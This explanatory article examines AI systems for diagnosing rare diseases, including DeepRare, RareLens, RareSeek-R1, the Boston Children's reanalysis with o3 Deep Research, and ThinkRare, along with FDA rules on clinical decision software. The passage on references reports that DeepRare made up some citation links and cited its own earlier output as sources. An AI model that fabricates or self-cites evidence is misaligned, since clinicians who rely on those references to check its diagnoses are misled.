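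DeepRare then checks the list. An agent looks up each proposed disease, and the central model uses what the agent found to judge whether the diagnosis is correct. If it rejects every disease, DeepRare searches more widely and starts again. Otherwise it ranks the diseases and writes a few sentences in support of each, with numbered references. Finally, a simple program removes any links that don't open. The check on the diagnoses is less independent than a second opinion, because the model that judges them also proposed them.

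### Accuracy from features and from exomes

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,401 cases covering 2,919 diseases. Given only the patients' features, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.2% of cases on average across seven public collections. The next best system, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before it answers, averaged 33.4%. The competing general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

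Accuracy differed greatly between collections. These are the four largest, including one from the developers' own hospital.

| Source of cases | Cases | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of metabolic diseases | 624 | 72.6% |
| Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 975 | 58.3% |
| Developmental disorders | 2,283 | 43.0% |
| Discharge summaries from a Boston hospital | 1,875 | 29.2% |

The 57.2% average gives a collection of 40 cases as much weight as one of 2,283. If we count all 6,401 cases equally, DeepRare's top match was right about 46% of the time. A physician whose patients resemble those in Boston should expect a lower rate.

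DeepRare also does better when its bank contains an earlier patient with the same disease. Among roughly 150 Xinhua patients whose disease was missing from the bank, top-1 accuracy was 37.3%. Those diseases were probably harder to diagnose anyway, because DeepSeek-V3 alone also did worse on them than on Xinhua patients in general. Even so, when a disease has rarely been described, its absence from DeepRare's list is weaker evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

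Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, mention studies in which two older language models, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, did worse than Exomiser when given only HPO terms. The newer GPT-5 did better than Exomiser in a test by Yang and colleagues on 1,197 cases described mainly by such terms. It ranked the correct disease first in 35.3% of cases, compared with 23.2% for Exomiser.

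For the 168 Xinhua patients with exome data, adding the exomes raised DeepRare's top-1 accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. Among 162 patients at a second hospital, in Hunan, DeepRare scored 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0%. DeepRare starts from Exomiser's ranking, so the comparison measures how much a language model adds by reassessing that ranking using the patient's information. It added about 22 correct top matches at Xinhua and nine in Hunan.

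One of these patients had poor vision and an abnormality at the back of the eye. Exomiser ranked a blood disorder first, but DeepRare correctly ranked an inherited disease of the optic nerve first instead. In another patient, who had poor growth and kidneys that failed to clear acid, DeepRare's top match was a disease of the gene *SLC4A1*. ClinVar listed the patient's variant as benign or likely benign, but DeepRare kept the gene at the top partly because Exomiser had scored it highly. A high score is a poor reason to discount a benign classification, and a careful physician might well have rejected the gene. But the correct diagnosis was DeepRare's second-ranked match, another disease of the same gene.

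### Five physicians and 163 cases

To compare DeepRare with physicians, Zhao and colleagues started with 200 outpatient cases from Xinhua Hospital and removed those that the physicians considered too poorly documented to diagnose, which left 163. The five physicians had each practised in rare diseases for at least ten years. They could use search engines and reference works but no AI tools, and they listed up to five diagnoses per case, giving fewer if they were confident.

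| | DeepRare | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first | 64.4% | 54.6% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top five | 78.5% | 65.6% |

The difference in first diagnoses is 16 of the 163 cases. The top-five comparison is less fair, since DeepRare always filled all five places and a confident physician might have given only one or two diagnoses.

The paper is unclear on how much the physicians knew about each patient. According to the main text, they and DeepRare received the same HPO terms, which software had extracted from the outpatient notes, but the legend to the results describes the input as the unprocessed notes. The difference matters because Xinhua records yielded an average of only four HPO terms, far too few to convey what a physician normally learns in a consultation. Either way, the physicians couldn't examine the patient, question the family or order a test.

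DeepRare's bank included 4,845 earlier records from Xinhua Hospital, so it could compare a new patient with previous patients from the same clinics, which a search engine doesn't allow. This is a legitimate strength, but part of the 16-case lead may come from the records rather than from better reasoning. Physicians who could search the same bank might have narrowed the gap.

### Accurate references and wrong diagnoses

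References let a physician check a suggestion instead of taking it on trust. Ten rare-disease physicians assessed the references in 180 of DeepRare's cases, with three reviewers for each case. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis. On average, 95.4% of the references in a case were accurate.

Some of the faulty references were links that DeepRare had made up. Others were real sources about the wrong disease, because DeepRare had misdiagnosed the patient. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), presents the 95.4% as expert agreement on the system's reasoning chains, but the reviewers scored individual references, not the steps that led from them to a diagnosis.

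Accurate references are common even when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose DeepRare's top match was wrong in 43% of the reviewed cases, in line with its average. Even if every faulty reference came from those cases, about 89% (1 − 4.6/43) of the references in them would still be accurate. A physician who finds that all the sources are real and relevant therefore learns little about whether the diagnosis is right.

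The errors themselves explain why. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which the correct diagnosis was missing from DeepRare's top five.

| Type of error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 41.0% |
| Chose a disease with nearly the same features | 38.5% |
| Chose a different disease with related biology | 15.5% |
| Stated a medical fact wrongly | 2.5% |
| Misused the evidence it had retrieved | 2.5% |

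A physician who checked only the facts and the references would catch about one in twenty of these failures. In the largest group, the conclusion was wrong even though every statement could be true. DeepRare sometimes gave too much weight to a positive antinuclear antibody test, which occurs in many conditions, and too little to a very low alkaline phosphatase level, which points to only a few.

DeepRare's top match for a baby who died soon after birth with high ammonia in the blood was OTC deficiency. The baby had CPS1 deficiency, which closely resembles it and blocks the same pathway for removing ammonia. The first reference was a real article about high ammonia in newborns, but it was relevant to both diseases and so couldn't help to distinguish them. A urine test for orotic acid often can, but the file didn't include one. The distinction matters to the parents because it affects the risk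 to another child. CPS1 deficiency is recessive, like Lena's disease, but the gene for OTC deficiency is on the X chromosome, so the risk of OTC deficiency depends on whether the mother is a carrier and on the child's sex.

The reference list for the baby's case also had problems that a reader could spot. Three of its eleven entries were diagnoses that a language model had generated earlier in the process, so DeepRare was partly citing itself. An entry cited to support OTC deficiency described a patient with propionic acidaemia, a different disease. Four reference numbers in the text had no entry in the list. DeepRare's automatic check would miss all of these problems because it tests only whether a link opens.

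*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a narrower system that takes two competing diagnoses and traces the evidence for each feature separately. That would suit the baby's case better than a list of sources supporting each disease. A physician reading DeepRare's output can do something similar by asking which finding or test would distinguish the first diagnosis from the second, and whether anyone has looked for it.

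### The argument against override

RARE Daily's *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) calls DeepRare a copilot for doctors, not a replacement, which leaves the final decision to the physician. This can reduce accuracy if physicians override a system that is more accurate than they are, even though most people would consider the arrangement safe. If the physicians in the 163 cases had always replaced DeepRare's first diagnosis with their own, accuracy would have fallen from 64.4% to 54.6%.

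An override can rescue one of the AI's errors or spoil one of its correct answers, so

final accuracy = AI accuracy + rescued errors − spoiled answers,

with each term a share of all cases. Out of 1,000 patients, DeepRare would be right about 644. Physicians who rescued 50 errors and spoiled 80 correct answers would bring the total down to 614. If they rescued 80 and spoiled 50, it would rise to 674.

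It is almost impossible to tell from the two accuracies alone how many of DeepRare's errors physicians could have corrected. DeepRare was wrong in 35.6% of cases, and the physicians, who were right in 54.6% of cases overall, could have been right in all of those cases or none of them. The table shows both extremes and the result if DeepRare and the physicians made errors independently, treating the physicians' average accuracy as that of a single physician.

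| | Greatest overlap in errors | Independent errors | Least overlap in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54.6% | 35.2% | 19.0% |
| Only DeepRare right | 9.8% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| Only the physician right | 0% | 19.4% | 35.6% |
| Both wrong | 35.6% | 16.2% | 0% |

In every column, the share of cases that only DeepRare got right is 9.8 percentage points higher than the share that only the physician got right. A physician who knows only that they disagree with DeepRare should therefore defer to it.

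Overriding DeepRare can still help if the physician has some ability to distinguish cases where only they are right from cases where only DeepRare is right. In the middle column, a physician who overrides in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second corrects 11.6% of all cases and introduces errors in 8.8%, raising accuracy to about 67%. To break even, they must be about 1.5 times (29.2/19.4) as likely to override in the first group as in the second. With the greatest overlap, the physician is never right when DeepRare is wrong, so overriding can't help unless the disagreement leads them to a diagnosis they hadn't considered.

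Only a case-by-case comparison of the answers can show which column is most accurate. In the Spanish consultations with a hidden AI assistant, physicians and software often made the same mistake independently, which suggests that the real overlap is greater than in the middle column. If so, physicians could correct fewer of the software's errors, and a successful override policy would be harder to achieve.

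### Evidence that is missing from the file

This arithmetic assumes that the physician and DeepRare have the same information about the patient, which is usually not the case in a clinic. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra information can matter. RareLens collects diagnoses from a panel of language models and combines them into one ranking, using a separate program trained on solved cases. The researchers tested it twice on 8,567 rare-disease cases, first with only what a doctor learns from the history and examination at a first visit, and then with the results of later investigations added, which could include laboratory tests, imaging, biopsies and genetic tests.

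| | First visit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| RareLens, top-1 accuracy | 65.5% | 88.4% |
| RareLens, top-5 accuracy | 79.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5, top-1 accuracy | 57.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, top-5 accuracy | 72.3% | 91.9% |

GPT-5 with the test results was much more accurate than RareLens without them, so the information made a larger difference than the choice of system. Similarly, a physician who is right less often than DeepRare on identical files may be right more often after seeing a result that DeepRare hasn't.

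The improvement probably overstates what one ordinary test would add. Some follow-up files must have included the test result that established the diagnosis. Many of the cases also came from published reports, whose authors already knew the diagnosis when they chose which findings to describe.

A new result doesn't always require an override, either, because the physician can often enter it into the program. If Lena's paediatrician adds the high guanidinoacetate and runs DeepRare again, creatine deficiency will probably move up the list and the disagreement may disappear. Overriding makes more sense when the evidence is hard to enter, such as the way a child moves, or when the program is likely to lose it.

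Coding features as HPO terms loses a lot of information. Yang and colleagues tested RareSeek-R1, their language model for rare diseases, on 4,306 hospital records. Its top-1 accuracy was 68.4% with the full text and 19.2% with only the HPO terms that software had extracted from the same records. The terms left out the course of the illness, many test results and the response to treatment. For example, there is no HPO term for taking sildenafil, a drug that can point to high blood pressure in the lungs. Some of the full records also contained genetic findings, which would have made those cases easier. Still, if the five physicians compared with DeepRare did work from HPO terms, their 54.6% is a poor guide to how well they diagnose patients.

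Physicians may not keep this advantage in gathering information, because some AI systems, such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO, can already ask questions and order tests in simulated cases.

### When physicians had the last word

Two of these systems have also been tested with physicians who could accept or reject the AI's answer, and the results support different conclusions.

Chen and colleagues gave 23 physicians from ten hospitals a mixture of 371 rare-disease cases and 916 others. When AI help was available, the physicians formed their own impression, chose whether to look at RareLens's answer, and then made the final decision. At the first-visit diagnosis, help turned 47.4% of wrong answers into right ones and 4.8% of right answers into wrong ones. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be subtracted directly. If physicians are right a fraction p of the time without help,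 the gain is 0.474(1 − p) and the loss is 0.048p, so the gain is larger unless p is above about 91%. No physician saw the same case twice, so both percentages also include ordinary differences between physicians.

Physicians did better with RareLens than without it, but worse than RareLens alone. RareLens alone both recognised the patient as high risk and listed the correct diagnosis in its top five for 52.3% of the rare-disease patients. Physicians with access to it managed this for 32.4%, and physicians without it for 7.0%. Giving physicians the final decision therefore lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points compared with accepting RareLens's answers. Part of this loss occurred before diagnosis, when physicians decided that a patient was unlikely to have a rare disease. Some may never have looked at RareLens's answer, so not every loss was a deliberate override.

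Yang and colleagues reported results more favourable to experienced physicians. Nine doctors diagnosed 110 patients with neurological or metabolic diseases from their full records, then repeated the task two weeks later with access to RareSeek-R1's reasoning. The AI alone ranked the correct disease first in 58.2% of cases.

| Physicians | Alone | With the AI | Difference from the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
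| Junior | 37.6% | 54.5% | −3.7 points |
| Middle | 47.9% | 59.7% | +1.5 points |
| Senior | 57.6% | 67.0% | +8.8 points |

The senior physicians were about as accurate as the AI, and with its help they did better than either had done alone, so they must have corrected its wrong answers more often than they replaced its right ones with wrong ones. The junior physicians improved the most, but would have scored even higher by copying the AI every time. In one case, a physician first diagnosed Angelman syndrome, the same wrong diagnosis that Lena received. The AI pointed out rapid weight gain and low muscle tone, and the physician changed the diagnosis to Prader-Willi syndrome, which was correct.

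There were only three physicians at each level, and seeing the cases a second time may have helped all of them. But we would expect this pattern from the arithmetic, and it fits a meta-analysis of 106 studies that Chen and colleagues cite. On average, people and AI working together were less accurate than the better of the two alone, and they tended to lose accuracy compared with the AI alone when the AI was the better one.

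Both tests used old records, so the physicians couldn't collect more evidence, which would have given them their best reason to disagree. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) notes that DeepRare's clinical impact is still unproven. A hospital that adopts DeepRare could measure how overriding it affects the hospital's own patients. For each case, it would need to record DeepRare's first answer, the physician's independent answer and final decision, and the diagnosis that testing eventually confirmed. It should also record any evidence that the physician had and DeepRare lacked, because a physician may be right to override DeepRare only in those cases.

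## Boston Children's Hospital: AI leads and human confirmation in 376 unsolved cases

Researchers tested DeepRare and RareLens on patients with known diagnoses, so they could mark each answer right or wrong. A team at Boston Children's Hospital instead gave a language model 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve, so the team needed further work to determine which suggestions were right. *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed diagnoses in 18 cases, or 4.8%.

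The team used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which searches the literature and writes a report with its reasons. OpenAI staff took part in the study. According to a reprint of NBC News' *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors*, o3 was the most powerful system available when the team ran the cases in 2025. The team didn't test the newer models that have overtaken it, so a current model might well find more.

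### From a genome to a short report

Sequencing a genome produces a table of about 500,000 rows, one for each difference from the reference sequence. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, describes the next steps in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), a discussion with three of the study's authors. Analysts remove the common variants, leaving several thousand, sometimes 10,000, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes.

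OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the case packet the model received, which included this shorter table but not the patient's name. The table showed how rare each variant was, its predicted effect on the protein, its ClinVar classification and the quality of the sequencing signal in each available family member. Most cases included both parents. The packet also gave the patient's age, gender and HPO terms, and sometimes a clinician's notes or a descriptive diagnosis. The notes or diagnosis could steer the model towards the clinician's existing opinion, as misleading reasoning did in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues.

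The prompt asked for the most plausible genetic explanation, with reasons that connected the patient's features, the inheritance pattern, the variant and the literature. It also warned against mistakes that human analysts make, such as trusting a variant that the sequencer had read too few times. Although the prompt asked for one explanation, Beggs says the reports usually named two to six candidates, and that "maybe none is the right answer".

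The team developed the prompt on cases that already had a diagnosis, and ran each case in the two larger groups twice. The model named the correct gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases of various rare conditions, and gave the correct diagnosis both times in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. Because the team was still correcting the prompt, these figures probably overstate how well the model would do on new solved cases.

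A third group had long-read genomes, which are made by reading longer stretches of DNA at a time. The model identified the correct gene in all 15 cases but found both disease-causing copies in only 12. Lena's disease is recessive, so if the model had identified *GAMT* but found only one of her two variants, a reviewer might have taken her for a healthy carrier.

Catherine Brownstein, another co-author, says she knew the model was ready when it got 19 of 20 solved cases right and the team looked into the twentieth. The model's answer in that case had looked like an error because it named two genetic causes and the clinicians had stopped at one, but the team decided that the model was right. The clinicians apparently rechecked the case because the model disagreed with them. If the model had repeated a wrong diagnosis from the file, the team would have counted it as a success.

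### Eighteen diagnoses

The team then ran the workflow on four groups of unsolved cases, many of which several laboratories and specialist teams had already examined.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% (4.9–17.6%) |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% (1.8–16.0%) |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% (0.1–3.6%) |
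| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% (1.7–40.5%) |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% (2.9–7.5%) |

More than half the cases were sudden deaths, many of which probably have no single-gene cause. Without them, the yield is 16 of 176, or 9.1%. A hospital considering the same approach would therefore learn more from the row closest to its own patients, although the psychosis group is too small to give a useful estimate.

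Seven of the 18 diagnoses were what the researchers call rediscoveries. Another team had already made the diagnosis, but it was missing from the record the Boston researchers were using. In the other 11 cases, or 2.9% of the 376, the workflow produced a new diagnosis. The rediscoveries are still good evidence that the model can be right, because other clinicians had reached the same answers separately. They also show that better sharing of records would have solved some cases without AI.

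In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A simpler program that compares old genomes with updated databases might have found these too. The Solve-RD and Genomics England reanalyses solved a smaller share of their cases than Boston's did, but the patients and the amount of earlier review differed. Measuring how much the language model added would require running both methods on the same patients.

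Some news coverage left out the total of 376 cases, so readers couldn't tell how many had gone unsolved. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reported that researchers had reviewed data from 18 patients, and a moderator of the health forum HIFA complained that *The Independent* had also omitted the total. About three weeks before the study appeared, OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026) credited the hospital's wider AI work with more than 40 diagnoses. That customer story doesn't give the number of cases searched or explain how the hospital confirmed the diagnoses, so the figure can't be compared with the study's 4.8%.

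One of the 11 new diagnoses was for Kyra, who had begun to walk on her toes at nine and needed a ventilator by 13. The model pointed to a variant in *HSPB8*, and when she was almost 28 the team diagnosed a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal protein builds up in muscle. There is no cure, but she told ABC News that it was "nice to have a name".

### What each human check can catch

The team defined what would count as a diagnosis before the study began. Reviewers had to classify the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified clinical laboratory had to confirm it, and the clinical team had to return the result to the family.

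At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate. They could reject a gene that didn't fit the child, a variant with a poor signal or an article that didn't support the model's claim. If each reviewer wrongly accepted one bad suggestion in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a hundred. But both could read the same explanation, so a persuasive error could mislead them both. The reviewers settled disagreements by consensus, which can't catch an error they both make. Consensus can also remove a right answer if the reviewer who doubts it is more senior or more insistent.

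The ACMG/AMP criteria then prevent a persuasive explanation from counting as a diagnosis without enough evidence. Suppose the model had proposed the epilepsy-gene variant for Lena, and the reviewers had accepted its argument that some carriers, like her father, stay healthy. The variant would still be classified as uncertain, so it couldn't count as a diagnosis. The criteria also exclude correct suggestions when the evidence is still too weak. Classifying a variant as pathogenic, even correctly, doesn't establish that it explains all of the patient's problems.

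Confirmation then had to come from a laboratory certified under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a US law of 1988. The law sets quality standards for laboratories that test human specimens to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, according to CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments*. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, a research laboratory is exempt only if it doesn't report results for individual patients. So when researchers in an exempt laboratory find a likely answer, a certified laboratory must test the patient before a doctor acts on the finding.

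The certified laboratory can catch sequencing errors, which were common among the candidates that Genomics England reviewed. If it uses a fresh sample, it can also find out that somebody mixed up two patients, but it can't tell whether a real variant is irrelevant. Lena's epilepsy-gene variant would have passed this test because she does carry it.

The clinicians who return the result have a last chance to compare it with the patient's current condition. An old research file may describe a child of four who is now fifteen, and a new symptom could contradict the diagnosis or point to a second one. This check works only if the clinicians examine the patient again and treat the laboratory's report as open to question.

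All these checks apply only to candidates the model has proposed, so they cannot catch a diagnosis it missed unless a reviewer happens to think of it. The study does not directly estimate how many diagnoses the model missed. If the model found 79% of those that were possible from the data, as it did in the solved neuromuscular cases, it missed about five. If it found half, it missed 18. The second figure may be closer, since several teams had already failed to solve these cases.

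A hospital could measure how many diagnoses the model misses by having geneticists reanalyse a random sample of cases without seeing its report. Until one does, a physician shouldn't treat an AI reanalysis that yields no diagnosis as evidence against a genetic disease. The study didn't systematically test the model on structural variants, repeat expansions (short sequences repeated too many times in a row), changes deep inside the non-coding parts of genes, or mosaicism. A patient whose disease has one of these causes may need a different test.

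### Confidence scores and what they mean

The model also scored its confidence in its answers. In the solved cases, the mean minimum score (apparently the lower score from the two runs) was 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for incorrect or unknown ones. The difference is large enough to help reviewers decide where to start, and OpenAI reports that the reviewers used the scores this way.

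A score of 85 would be a probability if about 85 of every 100 answers with that score were right. The researchers didn't calibrate the scores this way, and two averages aren't enough to tell whether the scores happen to fit. The averages also come from cases that all had a known genetic cause. Even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in unsolved cases, a high-scoring answer there is much less likely to be right.

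Suppose that 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong answers score above 80. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 solved cases and 1,000 unsolved cases. It assumes the model is right in 86% of the solved cases, as in the two larger test groups combined, and in 4.8% of the unsolved cases.

| | Solved cases | Unsolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 860 | 48 |
| Of these, scored above 80 | 688 | 38 |
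| Wrong answers | 140 | 952 |
| Of these, scored above 80 | 14 | 95 |
| Chance that an answer scored above 80 is right | 98% | 29% |

The real chance that a suggestion is right in an unsolved case may be somewhat higher, because some suggestions that nobody can confirm today will turn out to be right. But a reviewer who had seen the model succeed on solved cases could easily expect a figure near 98%.

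The reviewers could see the scores when they judged the candidates, which may have anchored their judgments. After a weak start, a reviewer may keep looking for supporting evidence if the candidate scored 90 but stop after ten minutes if it scored 40. High-scoring candidates would then lead to more diagnoses partly because reviewers worked harder on them, making the scores look more accurate than they are.

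Anchoring is unlikely to have produced many false diagnoses among the 18, because the definition of a diagnosis was strict. The greater danger is that reviewers dismissed correct suggestions with low scores, which would have left those cases among the 358 without a diagnosis. A hospital could reduce this risk by hiding the score from one of the two reviewers until that reviewer has recorded a judgment.

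In *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026), psychologist Aranzazu Viñas suggests that AI errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases because people learn poorly from weak and uncertain evidence. Her research suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgment even after new clinical information shows that it is wrong. She wants researchers to study whether this also happens in real clinics.

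### Correct suggestions that broke the rules

Reviewers would have lost some of the model's best answers if they had rejected every one that strayed from the data or the instructions. For example, one child had early psychosis along with heart, immune and developmental problems. The model's answer cited a run of low-quality variant calls on chromosome 22 as a sign that a piece of the chromosome was missing, and suggested 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The variant table listed no deletion, but genome sequencing confirmed the diagnosis.

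A sequencer reads less DNA from a region when one of the two copies is missing, which can make the calls there look unreliable. An analyst would normally discard such calls, and the prompt had warned the model to be careful with them. The model instead suggested a deletion, because the calls were close together and the child's features fitted a known deletion there. A physician shouldn't accept a deletion on this evidence alone, but a test can quickly confirm it or rule it out, so the suggestion was worth testing even though the variant wasn't in the file.

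In another case, the model was asked for a single-gene cause but returned variants in both *LAMA2*, which is linked to muscular dystrophy, and *FOXP1*, which is linked to a disorder of brain development. Together they helped explain the patient's muscle and developmental problems. In a third case, the model proposed a digenic explanation, in which variants in two genes, *TTN* and *SRPK3*, act together to cause one disease.

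Up to one in twenty diagnosed patients has two genetic diseases, so a prompt that asks for only one cause suits them poorly. The model sometimes named more than one cause anyway, but nobody knows how often it followed the instruction and left out a second disease. A safer prompt would ask for the best single explanation and then for any findings it doesn't explain.

Brownstein almost rejected another suggestion. The patient had vitiligo (a loss of skin pigment), a heart defect and high blood pressure in the lungs, and the model suggested the gene *S1PR1*. Her first reaction was "What? No." Then she read the model's sources, which included a paper from about 2000 that linked the gene to vitiligo. She says that a person searching the literature tends to stop around the fourth page of results, while the model had continued to about the thirtieth. The team is now investigating the idea with the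 scientist who first cloned the gene. It isn't one of the 18 diagnoses and may prove wrong, but reading the sources before deciding took her little effort.

### The work behind each diagnosis

The model took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News, or roughly 40 to 60 hours for all 376. The researchers didn't measure how long people spent checking its suggestions, how many false leads they followed or what the whole process cost.

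If the model produced two to six candidates per case, as Beggs describes, it would have produced roughly 750 to 2,250 in total, or about 40 to 125 for each diagnosis. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every candidate, each diagnosis would have taken about 40 to 125 hours of their combined time. The real figure may be much lower, because reviewers could dismiss some candidates at a glance and concentrate on those with high scores. It could also be higher for difficult variants, since Brownstein says an analyst may work on one for several hours before ruling it out.

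Even the upper figure could be worthwhile if conventional reanalysis takes longer. Brownstein once spent six years on a single family. But a smaller hospital with one geneticist and no research staff might not be able to do as much checking. It would then have to review fewer cases or check each one less carefully, and less careful checking would weaken the safeguards that made the Boston results reliable.

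The study also didn't measure whether the diagnoses changed the patients' care. Stav Rones, a Manton Center patient who was first misdiagnosed, explains in the OpenAI discussion that a diagnosis can help a family plan for another child or join a drug trial. If a child has died, the main benefit may be that relatives can learn whether they are at risk.

### When a family runs the reanalysis

OpenAI states that the study is not evidence that patients or clinicians should use its models to diagnose disease. But the researchers used a publicly available model, and parents who have their child's variant file could try something similar. They have good reasons to, since about 2,000 of the 5,000 families enrolled at the Manton Center still lack a diagnosis, and a hospital with that many open cases can't revisit each one whenever a new gene appears in the literature. Parents have only one case to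 follow, and they know details of their child's history that were never recorded as HPO terms.

Families who upload their own files would probably get less reliable results than the hospital did. The Boston team curated both the variants and the symptoms before giving them to the model, and an unfiltered file would contain many more sequencing errors. The model may still return a convincing report. Even with careful preparation, only about one case in 20 led to a confirmed diagnosis. Parents who don't know this may assume the first gene listed is the answer, and tell relatives or make decisions about another pregnancy before anyone has checked it.

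American laboratory law doesn't clearly cover this kind of analysis. CLIA regulates the testing of human specimens, but a parent working at home on a laptop analyses only data. CDC's *CLIAC Reg Assmt WG Final Report 2024* (2024), from a group advising the government, notes that people can analyse laboratory data in almost any setting. The group discussed whether data count as material "derived" from the body, and saw a need to redefine what a laboratory is. Certification of the laboratory that sequenced the child is not evidence of the quality of a later interpretation at home.

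If a parent arrives with a printout naming *GAMT*, the physician is the first human reviewer and may be the only one before a laboratory sees the case. The suggestion is worth checking even though it came from a chatbot, because a blood test for guanidinoacetate is simple and the disease is treatable. The physician should ask for the exact variants and the full report, including the other candidates. The original laboratory can then check the underlying reads and classify the variants under its usual rules. Nobody should start a risky treatment or diagnose relatives based on the report until the laboratory has done this.

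Families can also ask experts to do the reanalysis. The Manton Center accepts patients who refer themselves, which Brownstein considers important because medical teams sometimes block access to research. With a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the center is developing a low-cost tool for clinical teams elsewhere. Brownstein says anyone who wants a secure analysis with this workflow has to come to the center for now.

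### ThinkRare: choosing whom to assess

Families can ask for reanalysis only if someone has already considered a genetic disease. The ThinkRare algorithm, developed at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa, looks for children whom nobody has referred for genetic testing. According to the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*, it applies expert-written rules to about 300,000 patient charts and flags about five to ten children a month. The care team then reviews the chart and decides whether to refer the child.

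ThinkRare doesn't predict which disease a child has, so a physician who receives an alert has no named syndrome to anchor on, and the geneticist can begin with an open mind. A false alarm can still put the family through an appointment, a test and weeks of worry.

By February 2026, doctors had referred 41 flagged children to the hospital's geneticists, and 70% of those with results had a rare disease, according to the CHEO Research Institute (2026). The rate is about one third for children referred in the usual way, according to the University of Ottawa. Spichak reports 21 diagnoses by August and the same 70% rate, which implies that about 30 children had results.

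The 70% can't be compared with Boston's 4.8%, because these children were new to genetic testing and the Boston patients had already been through it. The 70% also reflects both the software's alerts and the doctors' decisions about which children to refer. At five to ten alerts a month, ThinkRare would flag 41 children in four to eight months. If it had been running for longer, the doctors must have chosen not to refer some flagged children, and the 70% doesn't show whether they were right.

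The rate also excludes children whom ThinkRare failed to flag. If 1% to 3% of the children in 300,000 charts have a rare genetic disorder, that is 3,000 to 9,000 children. Many already have a diagnosis, but a program that flags ten a month could be missing a large share of the rest. Alexandre White-Brown, who manages the project, acknowledges that records may be poorer for children who aren't White or who live in rural areas. Hospitals elsewhere in Canada are preparing to use ThinkRare, and their doctors will still need to refer children who worry them, even if the program doesn't flag them.

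## What regulators and professional bodies require of the clinician

Developers and hospitals leave the final decision about a suggested diagnosis to a physician, and so far the law does too. But most of the detailed rules apply to the companies that make the software. Those rules affect how much a physician can find out about a program, but contain much less about what the physician must then do.

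### When American law treats software as a medical device

In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, and FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains them.

1. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern from a measuring instrument.
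2. It must work with medical information, such as the symptoms and test results that clinicians mention when they discuss a patient.
3. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgment.
4. It must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law. It doesn't mention Face2Gene or Exomiser, so their classification here is an inference from its wording.

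Face2Gene appears to fail the first test. FDA counts an image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason, so a birthday photograph from a parent's phone qualifies. One of FDA's examples of a device is software that examines an abnormality's size, shape or appearance in an image and returns a prioritised list of possible diagnoses. This closely describes a syndrome shortlist. FDNA's description of Face2Gene as an informational tool doesn't change what the program analyses.

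A physician can't assume that FDA has checked Face2Gene's accuracy, because the program has no confirmed FDA clearance. The lack of confirmed clearance doesn't show that FDNA is breaking the law, since FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements against some lower-risk software.

Exomiser appears to fail the first test too. FDA regards a file of a patient's variants, even after filtering, as a pattern from a sequencing machine, and software that interprets the clinical relevance of such a pattern doesn't qualify for the exemption. The practical consequences are less clear, because the guidance doesn't discuss free programs that a laboratory runs as one step of its own test.

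| What the software analyses | Example | FDA's likely view |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of the face | Face2Gene | Device |
| A file of the patient's variants | Exomiser | Device |
| Symptoms and laboratory results | DeepRare with a clinic letter only | Exempt if it passes the other tests |
| One mutation result from an FDA-authorised test | A program that lists matching cancer drugs | Exempt if it passes the other tests |

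DeepRare would therefore move from the third row to the second when a physician adds an exome, although its top match was right much more often with exomes than without them. The exemption depends on the type of input, not on how accurate the program is. This makes some sense, because a paediatrician can check whether Lena has low muscle tone but can't check thousands of variants by eye.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers can't use this exemption. The American College of Radiology notes that online services that interpret medical images for consumers generally fall under FDA's authority. That could include FDNA's Family Health Checker, although FDA has separate, more lenient policies for some low-risk consumer products.

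### What independent review requires

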